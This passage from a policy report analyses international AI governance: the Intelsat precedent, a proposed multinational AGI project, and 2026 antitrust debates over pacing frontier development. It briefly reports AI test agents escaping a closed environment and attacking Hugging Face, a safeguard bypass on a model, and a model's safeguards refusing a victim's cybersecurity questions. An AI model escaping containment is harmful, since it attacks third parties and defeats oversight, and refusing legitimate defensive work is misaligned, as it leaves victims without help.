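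In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company half owned by telephone carriers and half by the public, to build a worldwide satellite communications system with other nations. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries agreed on interim rules for the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat. The preamble to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) cites a UN principle that all nations should have satellite communications "on a global and non-discriminatory basis". The members would own the satellites together, and Comsat would manage the system and hire other companies to develop the technology.

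Each member's quota set how much it invested and how many votes it had. The negotiators estimated quotas from long-distance telephone traffic and counted American calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam, so the United States got 61%, while Britain, in second place, got 8.4%. Countries that joined later could take at most 17% between them, and everyone else's quota would shrink in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 50.6% (83% of 61%).

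The United States could block anything, but it needed another 12.5% of the votes to pass 14 kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so at least one European government had to agree. For some of these decisions, such as those on budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days, and the United States could then go ahead with only those three countries' support. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

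The United States gained a good deal from sharing ownership of Intelsat. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Its satellites stayed above the same spot on the ground, as the American military wanted, and worked with simpler ground stations. The Soviet Union started a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small.

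In return, the other members got free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and their companies could compete for its contracts. The United States also had to promise to renegotiate the terms later. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, it could never have more than 40% of the votes, and Comsat gradually handed over the management. The agreement also made it easier for countries to set up regional satellite systems. American officials had expected to lose influence and accepted this because they cared most about the early choices.

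Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Then domestic and regional satellites took some of its business, and from the 1990s fibre-optic cables took much more. Competition in rich countries forced it to cut prices there, and because its rules forbade price discrimination, poor countries got the lower prices too. The rich members lost interest, and after the Cold War the United States had less need to court developing countries. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001, and the Luxembourg satellite company SES bought it in 2025.

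Forethought seems right to treat Intelsat as evidence that states can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology. But Intelsat lasted as an international body only while its largest member valued the cooperation. AGI would also be much harder for a government to share, because it would be useful to every army, whereas Intelsat's satellites carried messages and militaries kept separate systems for their secrets.

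### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill has drafted a treaty for an AI version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note he describes as work in progress and does not plan to develop further. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can.

The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of this group because he hopes China will join later as an ordinary member. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would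 otherwise happen, to get well ahead of everyone else.

The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally among them and half according to population. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, large companies and individual investors. Countries would vote in proportion to their ownership, and companies and individuals would have no votes.

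Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which rules the AI must follow and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the nine founders could therefore stop a major decision, however small their shares.

The two-thirds vote is a weaker check than it looks. If companies and individuals bought all of the 23% on sale, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 68%, enough to pass the threshold alone. Only the founders' vote would then restrain it. In any case, the other members could not outvote the United States, because they would never have two-thirds.

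MacAskill proposes safeguards beyond voting rules to stop the United States from taking over. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founders would have switches to shut them down. If engineers can make it work, the project would also encrypt the model's parameters and divide them among the founders, so that using them would require the consent of two-thirds. These safeguards may matter more than the voting rules, because a government that broke the treaty would also ignore its votes, but nobody has yet tested the safeguards on anything so valuable.

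Members would give up the right to train very large models on their own. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times the amount used to train GPT-4, and lets the project change it. A member could exceed the limit only with the project's permission and under its supervision.

Countries that stayed outside could remain in good standing if they kept to the same limit and did not attack members. They would get cheap access to some of the AI, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share the 10%. If the project were worth $10 trillion and 190 countries qualified, Jamaica's stake would be worth about $2.8 billion, or $1,000 per person, and India's about $92 billion, or roughly $60 per person.

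Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade. The sanction would give the treaty unusual force, but it relies on the same dependence that worried foreign users in June 2026. A government that fell out with the project could lose the AI its hospitals used, and the members would decide whether that government was in good standing.

MacAskill tentatively prefers such a project to regulated private companies, but he has serious doubts. He worries that it would be very unusual, that bureaucracy would lead to worse decisions, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development. He also expects many details of his proposal to be wrong. He favors the project largely to avoid two outcomes he considers worse, a world government dominated by one country and a race so close that no developer can slow down.

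He also argues that Washington would agree because it would share the costs, attract foreign talent and secure its supply of chips while still controlling most decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions. That makes American consent more plausible, but it also means a country such as Canada would give up its own frontier AI for little more than a share in a few vetoes.

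### A project without the United States or China

Other countries could instead build their own model together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published at Oxford, proposes this for "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research but too little money or computing power to compete alone. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, co-wrote the memo.

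Abecassis and colleagues argue that these countries otherwise face a choice between dependence and weakness. A country that adopts American or Chinese AI can lose its data or its access to the technology, and one that avoids foreign AI falls behind economically and militarily. Open-weight models are a partial way out, but Abecassis and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing to restrict the release of these models as they become more dangerous.

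Training is a fixed cost, so countries save money by sharing it. If ten countries equally split the cost of a $7 billion training run, each pays $700 million and gets a complete model. The table gives the memo's projected costs, in billions of dollars, for one leading training run and one leading computing cluster.

| Year | Largest training run | Largest computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
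| 2026 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 2027 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| 2028 | 6.6 | 20.6 |

A group of rich countries could afford these sums, but they are probably too low. The projections extend past growth rates, a method that Abecassis and colleagues warn is unreliable. They note that Anthropic's chief executive expected a single run to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. The sums also do not cover a year's work, because a developer needs several runs, many experiments and a large staff to stay at the frontier.

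Bridge powers start with little AI computing power. In Epoch AI's partial count of large clusters in October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The EU had committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, which would cover roughly half a year of Anthropic's spending at its recent rate. The EU's largest planned centres, five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each, are due by 2027.

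Abecassis and colleagues therefore don't propose to match American spending. They would concentrate on new methods and on making AI reliable enough for industries that cannot tolerate mistakes. They also hope to bring researchers home, since 87 of the 100 most-cited people in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But some of those 87 are foreigners who have settled into well-paid jobs at American companies and may be harder to bring back.

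The project would have a few main research sites, and its members would contribute money, computers, data or staff. Appointed managers would run it day to day, and governments would supervise them. Members might license the finished models to their own companies on good terms, but the memo leaves that choice and the voting rules to the founders.

The project's greatest weakness is its dependence on American-designed chips, which the memo assumes the members can keep buying. If Washington saw the project as a threat, it could extend its November chip licensing rule to the members, who would then struggle to train their next model.

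The project could still be worthwhile even if it never caught up. Members would have a second supplier for public services and a stronger position in negotiations with the American companies. A model a year behind would help them less in cyber defence, or if AI began to speed up its own development.

### Prices, dependence and political power

The table applies each scheme to the three harms that people fear from an AI monopoly.

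| Scheme | Prices | Dependence | Political power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open investment, several companies | Competition limits them | Home government can still cut off foreigners | Stays with founders and governments |
| Open investment, one company | Monopoly prices, partly returned to shareholders | Same risk, and no second supplier | One company and its home government |
| Windfall Clause | Unchanged, but the public gets part of extreme profits | Unchanged | Unchanged |
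| Intelsat for AGI | One seller, with cheap access promised to countries in good standing | Founders have a veto, outsiders have conditions | Mostly the United States, checked by its partners |
| Bridge-power project | An extra competitor, if its models are good enough | Lower for members, except for chips | Spread over more governments |

Only the Intelsat for AGI would replace a private monopoly, or a few private companies, with a public monopoly. Open investment with one company would keep the monopoly private but give it the state's protection. The bridge-power project would add a publicly owned competitor alongside the private companies.

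A public monopoly might not charge less than a private one. The original Intelsat's members had little reason to overcharge, because their ownership shares were roughly proportional to their use of the satellites. A country that made 2% of the calls owned about 2% of the system, so a price increase cost it about as much as it earned. Ownership of MacAskill's project would not be proportional to use. If India bought 5% of the project's AI and owned 0.9% of the project, $1 trillion in overcharges would cost India $50 billion and return $9 billion, while the United States would receive more than half of the total. The promise of cheap access for outsiders would therefore have to be specific enough to enforce, and the draft does not set a price.

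A share in the profits does very little to reduce dependence. A veto over when to release a model or hand over its parameters would help more, but MacAskill would give it only to the founders. Most of the world would still be a customer, though with written terms it lacks today.

A public project is hardest to judge on political power. Governments answer to voters and courts in a way that a company's founder does not, and a project with several governments would have partners who could object. But no government would have authority over a joint project with a monopoly on AGI, so only its own members could restrain it. MacAskill's kill switches and divided parameters are meant to give them the means to do so. These safeguards would not protect citizens of the founding countries if all those governments agreed to use the AI against them, for example for mass surveillance.

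The schemes also need different degrees of American consent. Washington could adopt open investment without a treaty, and would mainly have to let foreigners buy shares and promise not to seize them. An Intelsat for AGI would need a treaty that bound the United States, and MacAskill accepts that this would become likely only if American leaders came to believe AGI was near. The bridge powers could start their scheme without Washington's signature, as long as the United States kept selling them chips.

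## Would one developer be safer than several?

The Intelsat for AGI would be a monopoly by design, and MacAskill counts this among its main benefits in a note published by Forethought. His claim is a serious objection to a treaty against monopoly, because if one developer is safer than several, a rule that preserves competition could make AI more dangerous.

### Why fewer might be safer

The main worry about having several developers is that they will race to the bottom on safety. The philosopher Amanda Askell, who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and her co-authors call this "a collective action problem" in a passage that Lawfare quotes.

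Suppose two firms could each release a new model now or test it for another six months. If both wait, each earns $10 billion. If only one waits, it earns $4 billion and its rival earns $14 billion. If neither waits, hurried models cause accidents and each earns $8 billion. Whatever its rival does, a firm earns more by releasing now. Both therefore release, and each earns $2 billion less than if both had waited. A single developer with the whole market would earn $20 billion by waiting and $16 billion by hurrying, so it would wait. It might have other reasons to hurry, such as impatient investors or a government that wants new weapons before its enemies get them.

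MacAskill wants at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI so that the developer can slow down while AI is rapidly improving AI. He thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. The developer could also speed up the less dangerous uses of AI, ban the worst ones, and more easily prevent theft of the model's parameters (its weights).

The risk of theft grows with the number of developers partly because there are more targets. If each developer had a one-in-ten chance of losing its weights in a given year, and the chances were independent, the risk of at least one theft would be 10% with one developer and 41% with five. More developers also make it harder to contain dangerous abilities. Even if four restrict access to models that can help design a weapon, the fifth can still publish its own.

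Writers on AI governance sometimes call a monopoly run by many states an "international monopoly", and governments have discussed one before. In 1946 the United States proposed that a UN agency should own or control every uranium mine and plant that could lead to an atomic bomb, because the officials behind the idea thought inspectors could never keep up with rival national programmes. The plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, while the Americans wanted the agency working first. A monopoly on AGI would cause the same dispute, because other countries would have to stop their own frontier training before they knew how the monopolist would behave.

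### What rivals are good for

Rival developers can find each other's mistakes. Amazon, which also develops models, discovered a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable in June 2026. Anthropic could run the same test on other companies' models, which let it argue that the weakness mattered little. If there were only one developer, outsiders would have nothing to compare its claims with.

Having several developers also gives users an alternative when one system fails. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face could not use Claude to analyse the attack, because Claude's safeguards blocked questions about cybersecurity. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports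 that Hugging Face used the open Chinese model GLM instead. If a single firm controlled advanced AI and its safeguards blocked a victim's questions, the victim would have no other advanced model to use.

Competition can even improve safety, through what Amodei calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low, so copying them does not help enough. Competition also makes companies build faster. Still, a monopolist would have no rivals to imitate or lose staff to.

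MacAskill concedes that the project he proposes could reduce innovation. Its larger training runs would also bring AGI sooner, which he would gladly accept in return for the ability to pause and resume development.

A short-term monopoly might also be hard to end. His draft treaty is an interim arrangement that members must replace within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. The company in Davidson's scenario tries to turn its lead into permanent power within nine months. By the time the members renegotiated, whoever controlled the project might not need their agreement.

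### If the AI does what its owner wants

The argument for going slowly rests mostly on the fear that developers will lose control of their AI. If AI obeys, a pause is useful mainly for giving governments and workers time to adapt. However, AI may obey only because its developers took the time to make it obey, and developers in a race might skip that work. The case for caution is therefore strong until developers know how to control AI, and much weaker afterwards.

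The arguments about theft and spread still apply if advanced AI is controllable. Theft becomes more worrying, because a controllable model works as well for a spy as for its owner, whereas a model that nobody can control is of little use to a thief.

None of these arguments addresses the risk that the person in charge will misuse the AI. Suppose that whoever controls a developer has a 5% chance of trying to use its AI to dominate everyone else, and that a monopolist who tries will succeed. With one developer, the chance that someone succeeds is 5%. With five, there is a 23% chance that at least one tries, but the other four have similar AI and can resist. If they stop four attempts in five, the chance that someone succeeds falls to 4.5%. In this example, five developers are safer than one only if the others can stop an attacker at least 78% of the time.

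The disagreement in this invented example is over how well a rival's AI would work as a defence. It might work well against a company that tried to corner the economy or take over a government, because these plans need time, money and many computers. It would work poorly against an engineered virus. The example probably makes monopoly look better than it is, because it gives every controller the same 5% chance of trying. A controller without rivals would be more likely to succeed, and so more tempted to try.

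Rivals could also get much of the benefit of a monopoly by agreeing to slow down together. In the two-firm example, agreeing to wait earns the firms the same $20 billion a single developer would earn, and both survive to check each other. But competition law may treat such an agreement as a cartel.

### The call to pace the frontier

The idea became a live legal question on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build better AI. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarises his steps. Outside evaluators would get the same access to a developer's systems as its employees. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with governments involved where necessary. Coordination would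 eventually extend to authoritarian governments.

Anthropic adopted the first step on its own, and OpenAI promised to follow. The second step raised the competition problem, so Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver to let rival developers discuss joint limits on pace. According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his plan within hours. Musk doubted that research would slow but thought companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

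A government lawyer might see an agreement between the leading developers as a conspiracy to restrict output. Safety is a weak defence under American law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the Court said that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress.

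The companies did not agree on how much legal protection they needed. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that on 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. The same day, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of waiver requests and compared them to "moat digging". But by early October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

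### What the exemption bill would allow

Congress already had a narrower proposal, a bill introduced in July by senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican. It would protect developers from antitrust liability when they work together on certain security risks. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers theft or use of AI by countries such as China, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious damage to infrastructure, and loss of human oversight. It also covers AI that improves itself in a way that makes any of these likely, and unauthorised access to AI.

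The table compares the two kinds of cooperation that the bill would protect.

| | Sharing information or help | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Warning rivals about accounts that are copying a model | Three firms hold back new models for six months |
| Notice to the Justice Department | Not required | Required in writing beforehand |
| Who must prove good faith and a security purpose | The firms | The firms |
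| Express ban on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts | Yes | No |

The bill covers information sharing and also agreements to limit training, testing, use and release, which make up most of what a developer does. Most public descriptions of it concern information sharing. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, mentions only information sharing under what companies could do, although it notes that they must warn the Justice Department before any coordinated action.

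The missing ban in the last row matters more for boycotts than for price agreements. The firms have to show that security was their exclusive purpose, with at most an insubstantial part of the action serving any other. An agreement on prices would almost certainly fail that test. An agreement to release a model only to chosen customers might pass, although it would look much like a boycott to everyone left out.

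The firms could start as soon as they had sent the notice, without the Justice Department's approval. The department could ask a court to stop an agreement that failed the test or was likely to increase the risks overall. But the notice would be confidential, so customers might never learn why a model was late. The bill sets no time limit on an agreement and does not require the firms to let other developers join. A similar amendment, on file with the House Rules Committee since June, would also have sent the notices to the FTC and allowed the agency to go to court.

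The exemption's progress depended on the annual defence bill. Senators had secured a narrow version in that bill before negotiations over it ran into trouble, Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. By early November the House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate had not begun debate on its own after a failed vote in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, which made the bill's future still less certain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that legislators were still arguing on 1 December over the bill's contents, mainly chip exports. If the exemption does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.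 Two of them are well placed to do so, since Schiff will be in the majority and George Whitesides, a House sponsor, co-chairs a new cross-party group on AI safety.

### Is it a cartel?

The American Conservative makes the fullest case that pacing would create a cartel. It argues that AI developers lose money because each has to keep spending to avoid falling behind, and that an agreement to slow down would let them all cut spending without fear of being overtaken. It adds that start-ups and makers of open models would struggle with the accompanying rules. The article compares the plan to the National Recovery Administration, a New Deal agency that let industries write their own codes in the 1930s with protection from antitrust law. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* says that some legislators, regulators and smaller technology firms also worried about strengthening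 the largest companies. From the left, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The argument about spending is a good one, as the example of the two racing firms shows. Each gains $2 billion when both wait, whether they are preventing accidents or only protecting their profits, so their gain is no evidence either way. Waiting should be judged by whether customers and the public gain more in safety than they lose from delayed products and weaker competition, and the companies are poorly placed to judge that.

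Critics also distrust the evaluators. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no money from AI companies. According to The American Conservative, some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to that company's president, Amodei's sister. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) overstates the evidence when it claims that Anthropic and its associates directly control the institutions that would regulate AI, since a shared funder does not amount to control. But a government that relied on these evaluators would have good reason to choose and pay them itself.

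Chinese critics see the companies and the US government as partners in a scheme. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the pacing plan an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

The bill's defenders reply that current law already does harm. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who helped shape the bill, gives the example of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Chinese developers have done this on a large scale with American models. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. He also said that distillation had helped cut the American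 lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which left companies with less to rely on.

The defenders add that the bill would help start-ups, which are not members of the Forum and can't afford a legal review of every conversation. They point to a 2015 law that protects companies that share information about cyberattacks and has not led to any obvious cartel. The law is a better precedent for the first half of the bill than for the second, because companies that tell each other about attacks can still compete, whereas a joint delay restricts competition.

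There are two reasons to doubt that pacing is only a cartel. Anthropic says it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, without waiting for an agreement. Also, a cartel works only if it covers most of the supply, and open models are about four months behind the American leaders. If the leaders paused for six months and their followers did not, the followers would overtake them. But this also gives the leaders a reason to ask governments to restrict the followers, and if they did, critics would be right to suspect a cartel.

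### Slowing rivals without uniting them

Public supervision avoids most of the cartel problem. If a law requires each developer to pass a test before training or releasing a model, the developers don't have to agree on anything. Senators were discussing such a law in September, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). It would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors, and a company could challenge a blocked release in court. Amodei has since proposed similar legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules.

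Regulation can still favour large companies. A test that costs $50 million would take less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, but half that of a start-up earning $100 million a year. Legislators could require the test only for the most expensive training runs, or pay for it from public funds.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption and preferred official guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Guidance would be quicker to change than a law, but it would not stop customers or rivals from suing. If Congress wants an exemption, it could make abuse harder by ending each agreement after a few months unless the government renews it, publishing the notice once the danger has passed, and letting any developer join on the same terms.

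A single law could also require caution and prevent concentration. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants AI companies to hold a federal charter that they must renew every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that high-risk systems would need approval before release, and that a company could own AI infrastructure or AI models but not both. These ownership limits do not depend on the pace of development, so a government could enforce them while also requiring caution. Her framework is not yet a bill and does not define an AI company.

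Other countries have more at stake in how American developers cooperate than the American debate suggests. Just Security discusses a plan in which several developers would jointly limit new models to trusted partners at first, so that Chinese companies could not copy them. When Anthropic limited a model this way on its own in April, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could still get access to OpenAI's cybersecurity model. If the developers had drawn up one list together, an agency left off it would have had no other American supplier. An American antitrust exemption might not protect such a plan in Europe, as some American exporters found in *Wood Pulp*. The companies would have to prove to European authorities that the benefits to consumers justified the restriction.

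A treaty could allow joint restraint and still protect foreign customers by requiring equal treatment. The simple access rule tested against the June order would allow a six-month delay that applied to everyone, but it would prohibit a joint list open only to American organisations unless the United States could justify it on security grounds.
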